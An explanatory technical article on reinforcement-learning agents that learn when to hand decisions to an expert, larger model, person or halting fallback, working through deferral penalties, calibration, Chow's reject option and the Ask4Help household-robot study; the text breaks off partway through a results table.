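# Reinforcement-learning agents that learn to defer to a fallback

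## Background on handing a decision to a fallback

A reinforcement-learning agent normally makes every decision itself. Its designers can give it an extra action, called deferral, which hands the decision to something else, called the fallback. They subtract a small penalty from the agent's reward each time it defers. Training should then teach the agent when deferring is worth the penalty.

In *Ask4Help*, Singh, Weihs and colleagues (2022) built such an agent from a simulated household robot. The robot has to find an object of a given type, such as an apple, in a furnished home, and on its own it fails about half the time. The researchers left its navigation model unchanged and added a small second policy that picks either Agent or Expert at every step. When it picks Expert, a route planner with access to the full map supplies the next move. The penalty is ten points for a failed search,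 one point for the first call for help, and a further hundredth of a point for every step the expert takes.

In one recording that Singh and colleagues published, the robot cannot get past a chair to reach a laptop. The policy calls the expert, the expert steers the robot round the chair, and the search succeeds. Had the robot been able to get round the chair alone, the same call would have cost a point and bought nothing. The policy is meant to learn this difference, and to defer where the robot's own choice is likely to be worse than the expert's by more than the penalty. (An expert, in this literature, is a fallback that acts in the agent's place and that researchers assume to be more competent. Some papers call it an oracle.)

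### States, actions, rewards and policies

The state is the situation at a given step, including where the robot is, how the rooms are laid out and where the apple is. The robot observes only part of the state, through a camera, and keeps a running memory of earlier images. An action is one of the moves available to the robot, which here are stepping forward, turning left or right, looking up or down, and declaring the search over. After each step the agent receives a reward, which is a number and can be negative. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The robot's policy is a neural network.

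Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error. Nobody labels the correct move. The agent runs through many episodes, and the training algorithm changes the network's parameters so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more probable. The quantity to maximise is the expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms also estimate an action value $Q(s,a)$: the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on.

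Deferral fits into this scheme as one more action. Its reward is the task reward for that step minus the penalty for deferring, and the next state is the one that follows the fallback's move. The value of deferring in a given state therefore comes to reflect how well the fallback does there, without anyone specifying this by hand. The deferral policy is the rule that chooses between acting and deferring at each step. The deferral rate is the share of decisions handed to the fallback. It depends on whether decisions are counted by step or by episode, since an agent that defers on 5% of its steps may still defer at least once in every episode.

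Some agents ask for help without deferring. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Good Time to Ask*, gave a navigation agent an extra action, asking whether the target object is in view. The answer shows the agent where the object is in its view, but the agent still picks its own next move and can get it wrong.

### What takes over, and for what purpose

Deferring to a larger model serves mainly to save computation. A small model makes most of the decisions and passes on the ones it would probably get wrong, so the larger model runs only occasionally. The penalty represents the money or time each call takes. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) offer one way to define the total loss for choosing expert $k$, as $\alpha_k$ if the expert is wrong plus a fixed $\beta_k$ for using it. They also point out that training can use up some of the computation saved,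 because standard methods for learning a deferral rule run every expert on every training example. Their method reached the same accuracy with fewer than 40% of those queries.

Designers use a human as the fallback when the aim is to correct errors, since people often have information or judgement that the model lacks. The penalty for deferring then reflects the burden on the person's attention, which depends on the setting. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, by Amir, Kamar and colleagues, compares two settings. Someone helping an autonomous car to improve is already sitting in the car, so the number of trips hardly matters, but each demand on their attention does. An expert who comes to a laboratory to train a robot watches throughout, so the length of the session is what matters. *Ask4Help* applies a related idea by penalising its robot a hundred times as much for the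 first call as for each step of help, because a person who has already been interrupted loses little by giving a second instruction.

A halting fallback ends the task or does nothing, so it cannot complete a task that the agent would have failed. It is used to prevent harm, especially irreparable errors, which are mistakes whose consequences no later action can undo. The drawback is that work is left undone. Halting must also be safe in itself, which is usually true for a robot arm but not for a car in the fast lane.

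The purposes overlap, since a person who takes the wheel may correct an error and prevent an accident at once. But how to interpret a deferral rate depends on the purpose. A small model that passes nine questions in ten to a larger one saves almost nothing, while an agent that halts on nine tasks in ten is working as it should if those nine were dangerous.

### Three ways to obtain a deferral policy

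The household robot is trained by reward. It tries both deferring and acting, and learns to favor whichever earns more reward in total. This method requires many episodes, a realistic penalty, and a fallback that is available throughout training. A person is hard to keep available for that long, so Singh and colleagues used the route planner in place of the human who would answer in practice.

It takes less work to leave the agent unchanged, compute a score of how unsure it is, and defer whenever the score crosses a fixed threshold. One such rule, which Singh and colleagues used as a comparison, defers when the probabilities of the agent's two most likely actions are close. *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?* (2020) describes an even simpler rule, in which an agent that learns action values lets an expert play whenever its highest value falls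 below a set number. The agent called the expert many times during its first ten episodes, when it had not yet learned what to do. It then began to solve the task by itself, but less efficiently, because its values had risen above the threshold and the rule did not compare them with what the expert could achieve.

With a language model, the designer can also write the rule in words: "If you are not sure, pass the question to a person." This takes no training and no access to the model's internals, and anyone can change the rule quickly. It works only as far as the model can judge its own reliability, and the evidence on that is discouraging. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

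### Calibration, chance and unfamiliar situations

A confidence threshold for handing over decisions can be set sensibly only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers a calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. But calibration alone doesn't make the confidence score useful. A model that is right in 70% of cases and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, yet its score can't be used to choose which cases to hand over.

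For agents that act over many steps, Lin and colleagues show that calibration at each step does not imply calibration over the whole run. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each right with probability 0.9, and reports 0.9 confidence at each one. If its errors are independent, the chance of a flawless run is $0.9^{10}$, about 35%. If its errors always occur together, so that a run is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance is 90%. The agent reports the same confidence at each step either way, but the reason to call somebody at the start is much stronger if the errors are independent.

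Whether deferring helps also depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more knowledge would remove, such as the robot's uncertainty in a home with an unfamiliar layout. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance that would remain however much data the model had trained on, as with the toss of a fair coin. A better-informed fallback helps only with the first kind. An agent that defers because of the second incurs the penalty and gains nothing, unless the fallback is to halt and declining the bet has some value. A low confidence score alone is not enough to tell which kind is present. The line between them also depends on the information available. If two moles look identical in a photograph, an image classifier can only guess, but a doctor can order another test.

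Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it meets in use. The agent makes more mistakes under this shift, and its uncertainty score or deferral policy may not detect the shift because it is based on the same limited experience. For example, a network can assign high probability to one action in a scene unlike anything in its training data.

*Ask4Help* partly accounts for this. Singh and colleagues trained the navigation model on 45 simulated scenes, trained the deferral policy on the other 15, and tested both in new scenes. They say they split the scenes this way to imitate a user who receives a finished model and has a little new data. The split probably also helps keep the deferral policy from learning to call for help too rarely, because the navigation model would fail less often in scenes it had trained on.

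### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

The idea of letting a machine decline to decide, with a penalty for declining, predates modern reinforcement learning. Chow (1957) treated the automatic reading of printed characters as a statistical decision problem and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow's 1970 paper with the penalty-based model of rejection that the field still uses. If the penalty is 1 for a misreading and 0.1 for a rejection, the machine should reject any character it has more than a 10% chance of misreading.

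This rule is the best possible when the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that it is no longer the best when the estimates contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. This is why calibration matters so much in practice when deferring by threshold.

In reinforcement learning, the idea appeared in the 1990s as a way to speed up training, in *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Clouse and Utgoff, 1992) and then in Clouse's doctoral thesis, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996). In the resulting scheme, as Amir and colleagues describe it, the learner asks a trainer for advice when the values of its available actions are close together, which suggests that it has not learned which is best. It then takes the advised action and updates its values as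 though it had chosen that action itself. The trainer helps only during training, and the aim is an agent that no longer needs help.

Amir and colleagues tested this rule in the video game Pac-Man, with a fixed budget of advice, against the opposite rule, which is to ask when the values lie far apart, because a wrong move there would lose a lot of reward. Both rules beat learning without advice, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Letting the teacher watch and correct wrong moves in important states did clearly better. After 200 training episodes, that strategy earned an average reward of about 3,056, against 2,688 for the next best, though it took far more of the teacher's attention. The learner's own value estimates are still noisy at that stage, so they are a poor guide to where it needs help. An agent that must decide for itself when to defer has this problem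 from the start.

Chow's model has a different limitation. A rejected character costs the same whatever happens to it next, whereas in practice somebody usually has to read it, and that person may be wrong too. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, put this second decision-maker into the objective and called the result learning to defer. Let $s=1$ if the model passes a case on and $s=0$ if it answers, let $\ell_M$ and $\ell_D$ be the losses of the model and of the outside decision-maker on that case, and let $\gamma$ be the penalty for passing. The two objectives, for a single case, are

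$$\text{rejection: } (1-s)\,\ell_M + s\,\gamma \qquad\qquad \text{deferral: } (1-s)\,\ell_M + s\,(\ell_D + \gamma).$$

If the decision-maker's loss is the same constant $\alpha$ on every case, lowering the deferral penalty by $\alpha$ makes the deferral and rejection objectives identical. Rejection is thus the special case of deferral in which the fallback is equally good on every case. A fallback that halts the agent is close to this special case if stopping leads to about the same loss in every state.

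The special case is rarely realistic when the fallback is a person. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on non-pigmented melanoma. A rule based on the model's confidence would send those patients to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising non-pigmented melanoma, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. A threshold on the model's output cannot account for the doctor's weakness, so they also trained a deferral rule that takes the patient's data as input and can learn where the doctor is weak. In their experiments, this made the combined system more accurate and less biased than rejection did, though they simulated the decision-makers because data on real ones were hard to get.

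Later theory keeps the same structure. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) treat each expert, human or machine, as an extra label whose cost can vary from case to case. Minimising the resulting loss directly is computationally intractable for most kinds of model. Much of their work therefore concerns substitute losses that are easier to minimise and provably lead to the same answer.

All of this concerns separate cases with known correct answers. The household robot's decisions are connected, because when it hands a step to the expert, the expert's move changes what the robot sees next and whether it will need help again. There is also no label showing whether handing over was right, so the only evidence is the whole episode's reward.

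## When deferring pays, and how the choice is trained

An agent should defer when the expected reward from deferring is higher than the expected reward from acting itself. For a single decision, this comparison takes a line of algebra. It is harder when decisions affect one another, and harder still when the agent has to learn when to defer from rewards alone, without knowing how reliable it or its fallback is.

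### One decision, with an expert to call

Suppose a right action earns 1 and a wrong one costs $L$. The agent would be right with probability $p$ and the expert with probability $q$, and deferring costs the penalty $c$. The expected rewards are

$$\text{act: } p - (1-p)L = p(1+L) - L, \qquad \text{defer: } q(1+L) - L - c.$$

Deferring pays when the second is larger, which means

$$(q-p)(1+L) > c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p < q - \frac{c}{1+L}.$$

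The factor $1+L$ is the difference in reward between a right and a wrong decision, and $q-p$ is how much more often the expert is right than the agent. With $q = 0.95$ and $c = 0.2$, the agent should defer below $p = 0.85$ if $L = 1$, and below $p = 0.93$ if $L = 9$. So an agent that is right 90% of the time should act alone when the penalty for a mistake is small ($L = 1$) and defer when it is large ($L = 9$).

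In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues proved that a rule of this form is the best for any fixed pair of classifiers. They count an error as 1 and a right answer as 0, so their penalty corresponds to $c/(1+L)$ here. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) shows that with several experts and no penalty, the best rule is to follow whichever of the model and the experts is most likely to be right.

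A wrong choice loses the difference between the two expected rewards. Near the threshold this loss is tiny. With $L = 1$, an agent that acts alone at $p = 0.84$ loses 0.02 by not deferring. Far from the threshold, the two kinds of mistake lose very different amounts. With $L = 9$, failing to call the expert at $p = 0.50$ loses 4.3, while calling when the agent is just as good as the expert loses only the penalty of 0.2. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of systems that choose between language models, notes that most of them combine error rate and cost into a single score. Such a score cannot distinguish an expensive but harmless choice of model from a cheap one that gives a wrong answer. Letting $L$ vary from case to case would be one way to distinguish them.

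### When the fallback can only stop

A halting fallback earns nothing for the task, so stopping is worth $-c$ however hard the case is. The agent should stop when $p(1+L) - L < -c$, or

$$p < \frac{L-c}{1+L}.$$

With $c = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.40 for $L = 1$ and 0.88 for $L = 9$. The threshold no longer depends on the expert's reliability $q$, so for a given $c$ and $L$ the choice depends only on the agent's own chance of being right.

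This is Chow's reject option in different units. Compared with a correct action, stopping loses $1+c$ and an error loses $1+L$, so the agent should stop when its chance of error exceeds $(1+c)/(1+L)$. For $c = 0.2$ and $L = 9$, that threshold is 1.2/10, or 12%.

The thresholds for stopping and for calling the expert are far apart at $L = 1$ (0.40 and 0.85) but close at $L = 9$ (0.88 and 0.93). An expert can still earn the reward for success, which stopping gives up, but that reward matters little once the penalty for a mistake is nine times as large. At $L = 1$, an agent that correctly picks the likelier of only two possible actions is right at least half the time, which is above the 0.40 threshold, so it never has reason to stop. Rewards that teach language models to decline questions depend on the same comparison, so they too have to penalize wrong answers heavily enough.

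### The least certain case is not always the one to hand over

The agent should defer when the expert adds enough expected reward to cover the penalty, and this can happen in the cases the agent is better at. Suppose $L = 1$ and $c = 0.2$. If the agent is right with probability 0.30 and the expert with probability 0.35, acting alone earns $-0.40$ on average and deferring earns $-0.50$, so the agent should act. If those probabilities are 0.80 and 0.95, acting earns 0.60 and deferring earns 0.70, so the agent should defer.

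If the agent could also stop for the same penalty, it should stop in the harder case, since $-0.20$ is better than both alternatives. Some cases are too hard for anyone available, so an agent whose only fallback is an expert has no good option for them.

According to Jitkrittum and colleagues, a threshold on the agent's own confidence does as well as the full rule if sorting cases by $p$ puts them in the same order as sorting them by $p-q$. This holds when the expert is equally reliable on every case. It can fail when the expert is a specialist, for the same reason as with the doctor who was worse at non-pigmented melanoma. It can also fail when some of the labels are random, because both models do no better than chance on those cases and deferring doesn't help. In both settings, they improved on the confidence threshold by training a separate model to estimate how the two classifiers compare.

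### Decisions that affect later ones

For an agent that takes many steps, the immediate reward is only part of what deferring changes. Let $V(s)$ be the total reward to expect from state $s$ onward if the agent acts and defers as well as it can, with all later penalties subtracted. If $r$ is the reward for the current step and $s'$ the state that follows, the two choices are worth

$$Q(s,\text{act}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,], \qquad Q(s,\text{defer}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{fallback}}[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,] - c,$$

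where the subscript shows whose action leads to $s'$. The agent should defer when the second value is larger.

For example, an agent might face a ten-step task in which any error spoils the result, but nobody finds out until the end. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent gets nine of the steps right with probability 0.99 each and the remaining one with probability 0.60. The expert is right with probability 0.95 at every step, errors are independent, and each call to the expert reduces the reward by 0.05.

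| Deferral policy | Chance of success | Total penalty | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defer | $0.99^9 \times 0.60 \approx 0.55$ | 0 | 0.55 |
| Always defer | $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Defer once, at the weak step | $0.99^9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.87$ | 0.05 | 0.82 |

Always deferring does badly mostly because of the ten penalties. But even without the penalties, deferring would be a poor choice at the nine strong steps, where the expert is less reliable than the agent.

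The call at the weak step raises the chance of success by $0.35 \times 0.91$, about 0.32. The factor 0.91 is the chance that everything else goes right, so a call is worth less when the rest of the task is likely to fail. Suppose the agent were right only 80% of the time at the other nine steps. A call at the weak step would then raise the chance of success from about 0.081 to 0.128, a gain smaller than the penalty of 0.05. Calling at all ten steps would still earn about 0.10 after penalties, against 0.08 for never calling. Ten calls are worth making even though one is not, because each call raises the value of the others. In this version of the task, the agent should defer at every step if the penalty is below about 0.052 per call, and never defer if it is higher.

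Future calls can also change where an agent should go. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a slippery grid world, where the agent's chosen move often turned into a random one and landing in a trap ended the episode. An expert's moves never slipped. One map had a short but dangerous passage to the goal. An agent trained with the expert available, at a penalty per call, learned to head for the passage and call for help there. A second agent had trained alone and called the expert only in use, when its estimated uncertainty was high. It tended to steer around the danger and earned less. The first agent's values included the help it would receive later, and the second agent's did not. (An agent can also change its route to avoid paying the penalty, which is a problem of its own.)

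### Calling before a step that cannot be undone

Suppose the weak step in the ten-step task is the fourth. An agent working alone has a 45% chance of failing overall just before that step, and the same chance just after it, because the agent cannot see whether the step went wrong. But calling the expert for step four gains 0.27 after the penalty, while calling for step five loses 0.07, because the agent does step five better than the expert. An alarm set to a fixed risk of failure would go off at both moments or at neither.

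For this reason Lin and colleagues argue for judging an intervention by how much it changes the outcome. For an intervention $i$ after history $h$, they compare expected utility $U$ with and without it:

$$A_i(h) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{do}(i), h] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h].$$

Opening the wrong file may carry the same risk of failure as emailing the wrong person, but it is easy to reverse, while the email may be impossible to undo. After an irreparable error, a more competent expert can do little in the remaining steps.

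Calling for help at the first sign of doubt isn't always right, because waiting can bring information. An agent that looks round a corner may find that the way is clear. Lin and colleagues describe sequential deferral as an optimal-stopping problem, in which waiting may reveal whether the agent needs help, but the agent may also take an irreversible action in the meantime. Waiting carries little risk while the next few steps can be undone, so a good time to call is often just before a step that can't be undone.

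Deferring late can still help if the fallback can undo the damage. The robots in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) practise on their own for long periods and sometimes get into states they can't get out of. A learned classifier estimates whether the current state is reversible, and the agent requests a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5. The reset lets training continue from a fresh start, but there may be no equivalent way to recover from a mistake with real consequences.

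Interrupting a task can also do harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) examines language-model agents that receive corrections from a critic partway through a task. The corrections saved some runs that would have failed and caused others to fail that would have succeeded. Even an idealised critic improved success by only about one to three percentage points, and the paper advises against intervening in the earliest steps. These agents stayed in control after the correction, so the result does not apply directly to an expert who takes the action itself. It is still a reason to measure $q$ from the states in which handovers happen, because an expert who is right 95% of the time from a fresh start may do worse when it takes over a half-finished task.

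### How training finds the rule from reward

None of these calculations is available to the agent, which has no access to $p$ or $q$. Policy-gradient training, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, can find the rule anyway. Take a single kind of situation and let $d$ be the probability that the agent defers, controlled by a parameter $\theta$ through $d = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Its expected reward is

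$$J = d\,[\,q(1+L) - L - c\,] + (1-d)\,[\,p(1+L) - L\,],$$

and the slope of $J$ with respect to $\theta$ is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = d(1-d)\,\big[(q-p)(1+L) - c\big].$$

The term in square brackets is positive exactly when deferring is the better choice. Gradient ascent on $\theta$ therefore makes deferring more likely in those situations and less likely in the others.

The algorithm estimates the slope from samples. Fang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning*, trained small language models to call a larger one in this way. For each question $x$ the small model produces $G$ responses, some of which answer and some of which call for help. If response $y_i$ earns reward $r_i$ and the group's average is $\bar r$, the estimate is

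$$\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

The gradient term is the direction in which moving the parameters makes response $i$ more probable. The algorithm moves them in that direction if the response did better than the group's average and in the opposite direction if it did worse.

Suppose a model generates eight responses to one question, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a penalty of 0.2 for calling a larger model. Four responses answer alone, and one of them is right. The other four call the larger model, which is right, so each gets 0.8. This is above the average reward of 0.525, so calling on questions like this becomes more likely. The one right independent answer also becomes more likely, so the model can get better at the task while it learns when to call. If all four independent answers had been right,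 the average would be 0.9 and calling would become less likely.

When a task has many steps, the total reward for a run contains little information about which call helped, and averaging out the noise takes many runs. Singi and colleagues counted about 70,000 expert calls to train each of their penalty-based agents on a small grid that was fully visible to the agent.

### Collapse into always or never deferring

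Some trained agents learn to always defer or never defer, and in some cases that is the best policy under the reward. Calling every time is best if the penalty is zero and the expert is better everywhere, which is why Singi and colleagues introduced their penalty. If the penalty exceeds $(q-p)(1+L)$ in every situation, the agent should never call.

In experiments by Fang and colleagues, models earned 1 for a right answer of their own and less for a right answer obtained by calling the fallback, so the difference worked as a penalty for calling. When a successful call earned nothing, the models had no incentive to call, and accuracy stayed relatively low. When the reward for a successful call was the full 1, they called every time and lost their ability to reason. Accuracy then stuck at about 30%, because the researchers allowed calls on only 30% of questions. Values in between worked well,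 but the good ranges for two models on the same mathematics problems did not overlap (roughly 0.25 to 0.45 for one and 0.55 to 0.70 for the other), so a penalty that suits one model can't simply be copied to another.

Tuning the penalty may also be a hard way to get an agent to ask for an intermediate amount of help. On the map with the dangerous passage, Singi and colleagues tried a range of penalties, but none produced an agent that could finish with two calls. They suggest that a high penalty distorts the original reward and interferes with learning the task. Judging by the ten-step example, another possible cause is that no fixed penalty makes the desired number of calls optimal.

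Agents can also collapse to one option when the reward favours a mixture, because early training has left the other option almost untried. The factor $d(1-d)$ in the slope is 0.25 when the agent defers half the time and about 0.01 when it defers 1% of the time, so learning is about 25 times slower at 1%. With groups of eight responses and a 1% chance of deferring, more than 90% of groups contain no deferrals and so provide no evidence about whether deferring would have been better.

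When calls depend on one another, the starting point of training can determine which policy the agent learns, even with unlimited samples. In the version of the ten-step task with nine steps at 0.80, always calling is better than never calling. But an agent that never calls loses reward if it tries a single call, and one that always calls loses reward if it skips one, so training that makes small changes can settle at either extreme.

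The problem gets worse when the agent is learning the task at the same time. Fang and colleagues warn that if most early responses call for help, the small model gets too little practice solving problems itself, so its $p$ stays low and calling remains the better choice. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) analyses a similar loop inside neural networks that divide their inputs among sub-networks. In its idealised model, a sub-network with a very small early advantage receives more inputs, learns faster, and eventually receives all the inputs. Singh and colleagues froze their household robot's navigation model before training the deferral policy, so the robot cannot fall into this loop.

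A designer can reduce the guesswork by scaling the penalty to the task. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, set it as a fraction of the expert's average reward per step. At a fraction of 1, an agent that defers throughout earns about nothing, which gives the penalty a meaning across different games. Another option is to fix the deferral rate and let the penalty adjust. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, every limit on how often a classifier defers corresponds to some penalty. *Joint Continual Learning of Local Language Models and Cloud Offloading Decisions* (2026) searches for that penalty during training. If $\lambda$ is the current penalty, $\hat d$ the share of responses in the latest batch that called the larger model, and $\tau$ the target share, the update is

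$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat d - \tau)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Too many calls raise the penalty and too few lower it. The paper's argument is that a fixed penalty needs retuning by hand whenever the tasks change or the model improves, and its experiments found steadier use of the larger model with the adjustable one. But a target rate controls only how often the agent defers. If the new tasks are much harder, it will force the agent to keep cases that it ought to hand over.

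*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes training in which coding agents receive a reward signal for each question they ask a person, and a gate prevents them from settling on never asking. Collapse toward one option also happens outside reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* reports work by Lai and Ye on routers that predict a score for every available model. As the budget grew, these routers chose the most expensive model too often, even when a cheaper one would have been enough.

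### What a deferral policy reveals about uncertainty

If training on single decisions has worked, the agent defers when $p$ is below $q - c/(1+L)$ and acts when it is above. An observer who sees the agent defer learns little more than that $p$ is below this threshold. With $q = 0.95$, $L = 1$ and $c = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.85, so the agent should defer both at $p = 0.84$ and at $p = 0.10$. Training pushes the policy's probability of deferring towards 1 in both cases, so that probability does not measure confidence.

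The learned threshold is also right only for the expert and penalties used in training. If a new expert is right 80% of the time, the threshold should fall from 0.85 to 0.70, but the trained policy will keep deferring up to 0.85, including in some cases where the agent is now more accurate than the expert. If the penalty for mistakes, $L$, rises from 1 to 9 after training, the agent will keep acting alone between 0.85 and 0.93, where it should now defer. A designer with calibrated estimates of $p$ and $q$ could calculate the new threshold without retraining.

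A deferral policy may not draw on the agent's own uncertainty. Danesh and colleagues trained deferral policies by reinforcement learning in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot manipulation, and varied what the policies received as input. In 15 of the 19, policies whose input included the raw observation did better than those given only the acting agent's internal features or its action probabilities. They conclude that an agent trained only to work alone does not acquire uncertainty information that is both helpful and easy to extract. A policy that does well from raw observations may just have learned to recognise where the agent tends to fail.

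That kind of recognition may not survive distribution shift, and these results do not test whether it does. Danesh and colleagues trained their reinforcement-learned policies with access to the test environments and the test expert. Neither would be available in the setting they study, so they treat the results as an upper bound.

Some evidence suggests that deferral can transfer between tasks. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a model trained to ask for help on database-query tasks alone also asked better questions on software-engineering tasks, and the reverse held too. The paper presents this as its strongest evidence that knowing when to ask is a general skill. However, both kinds of task involve writing code and provide the same way to ask a person for help, so the transfer is between similar tasks. The result makes it less likely that the model merely memorised a list of hard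 cases, but it gives no upper limit on how often an agent will fail to ask on less familiar tasks.

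## A simulated household robot that learns to call an expert

The household robot built by Singh and colleagues is an early demonstration that an agent can learn from reward when to defer. Two years earlier, *Just Ask* (2020), by Chi, Shen and colleagues, used reinforcement learning to teach an instruction-following navigation agent to ask people for help. According to Singh and colleagues, that method required retraining the whole agent and adding rewards to prevent degenerate behaviour. They wanted a deferral policy that anyone could add to a finished agent.

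### The tasks, the agent and the expert

The robot attempts two tasks in simulated homes. In the object search, it succeeds if it ends the episode with an object of the right type in view and within one metre. In room rearrangement, it receives images of the room's current and intended states at every step and has to move the objects back into place. EmbCLIP, the agent with the best published results at the time, controls the robot in both tasks. On its own, it finds the object in 52% of searches and restores the room in 7% of attempts.

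EmbCLIP consists of an image encoder, a recurrent network that keeps a running memory, and an output layer that picks the next move. The deferral policy is a small network that reads the frozen agent's memory. Training this small network took 15 million simulated steps, or about seven hours for the object search at the reported speed of 600 steps per second.

Each call to the route planner returns one move along the shortest path to the object. The policy then chooses again, and the agent regains control as soon as the policy picks Agent. (Danesh and colleagues list this system among those that can hand over control but cannot take it back, which doesn't fit a policy that chooses again at every step.) For rearrangement, a hand-written program replaces the planner.

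### The reward

For the object search, the total reward for an episode, leaving out discounting, is

$$R = -10F - A - 0.01\,n,$$

where $F$ is 1 if the search fails and 0 otherwise, $A$ is 1 if the policy calls the expert at least once, and $n$ is the number of moves the expert makes. There is no payment for success. A successful search simply avoids the charge of ten points. Adding ten points to every episode would turn that charge into a payment for success without changing which policy is best.

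The robot loses $1 + 0.01n$ points when it calls the expert for $n$ moves, so calling is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than $(1+0.01n)/10$. For 17 moves, the average per search in one test, that is 11.7 percentage points. After the first call, a further expert move needs to add only 0.1 percentage points.

This reward did not work for rearrangement. The agent fails at about 93% of attempts, and a penalty for failure at the end of the episode was too sparse a signal to learn from. Singh and colleagues instead used the reward that other researchers had used to train agents on the task, and set the penalties at 0.5 for the first call to the expert and 0.02 for each step the expert takes.

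### One policy for several users

Some people would happily help a robot several times a day, while others would find that disruptive. If a separate policy is trained for each preference, the amount of training grows with every preference added, and the policies learn nothing from each other.

Singh and colleagues instead trained one policy on 30 versions of the reward. The penalty for failure ranged from 1 to 30 points, while the penalties for calling the expert stayed the same. They drew one version at random for each training episode. A lookup table, learned along with the rest of the policy, turned the version's index into 12 numbers, which the policy received as an extra input. The policy could therefore learn to call more often when the input stood for a high failure penalty. After training, there is no reward to compute, but the user can still choose an index, and the policy behaves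 as it learned to for that version.

Varying only the charge for failure is enough because the best policy depends on the ratio between that charge and the penalties for using the expert. At a charge of 1, calling is never worthwhile, since a call for even one expert move subtracts 1.01 points. At a charge of 30, calling for 17 moves is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by 3.9 percentage points. The index doesn't determine how often the robot calls, though. A user who wants at most one call a day would have to try several settings to find a suitable one, and might have to do so again in a home where the robot fails more often.

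### Success rates and the amount of help

The deferral rate here is the share of steps that the expert takes, in homes new to both networks.

| Task | Deferral policy | Deferral rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object search | Never defer | 0% | 52% |
| Object search | Trained | about 12% | 86% |
| Object search | Trained, set to call more often | 17% | over 92% |
| Object search | Random | 41% | over 90% |
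| Rearrangement | Never defer | 0% | 6.9% |
| Rearrangement | Trained | 39% | 90.4% |
| Rearrangement | Confidence threshold | 48% | 81.4% |
| Rearrangement | Looser confidence threshold | 63% | 89.9% |
| Rearrangement | Random | 40% | 77.5% |
| Rearrangement | Random | 70% | 89.6% |
| Rearrangement | Always defer | 100% | 92.8% |

The confidence threshold, a rule from *Just Ask*, compares the agent's two most likely actions. In the object search, the trained policy beat it at every deferral rate. When the researchers limited the expert to 20 moves per search, the trained policy succeeded in 70% of searches and the confidence threshold in 61%. The comparison put the trained policy at a slight disadvantage, because its agent had trained on three quarters of the available scenes, while the baselines' agents had trained on all of them.

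For rearrangement, most of the improvement comes from having the expert at all. Handing over 40% of steps at random raises success from 7% to 77.5%, and letting the trained policy choose the steps adds another 13 percentage points. The policy's advantage looks larger when measured by how much expert help it saves, since random deferral has to hand over 70% of steps to reach about the same success rate.

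The share of steps handed to the expert can also overstate how much work the expert is spared. Singh and colleagues trained another deferral policy for an agent that moved at random. It handed over 99% of steps, and the expert made 27 moves per search. With EmbCLIP, the expert took only 12% of steps but still made 17 moves per search. The percentages differ so much because EmbCLIP makes about 157 moves of its own in an average search, many of them presumably wasted. A person steering the robot by hand would make ten fewer moves per search with EmbCLIP than with the random agent, but would wait much longer for the result. The robot would also be more reliable, since the policy with the random agent succeeded in only 76% of searches. The paper does not give the share of searches with at least one call, which matters most to a person who dislikes interruptions.

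Comparing the trained policy with a fixed schedule helps test whether timing matters. If the agent always makes 10 moves, then the expert makes 20 and the episode ends, 46% of searches succeed. With 40 expert moves, 82% succeed. The trained policy reached 86% with an average of 17 expert moves. Some of that gap may be due to the time available, because no scheduled search could last longer than 80 moves.

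### Experts that make mistakes

The planner almost never fails, so it is a poor model of a person. Singh et al. point out that anyone with such a planner in a real home would use it instead of the agent. They therefore tested the planner-trained policy on 131 searches with other experts. In some runs, eleven colleagues steered the robot using its camera image and an overhead view of the home. In others, the expert was the planner with some of its moves replaced by random ones.

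| Expert | Deferral rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 55.7% |
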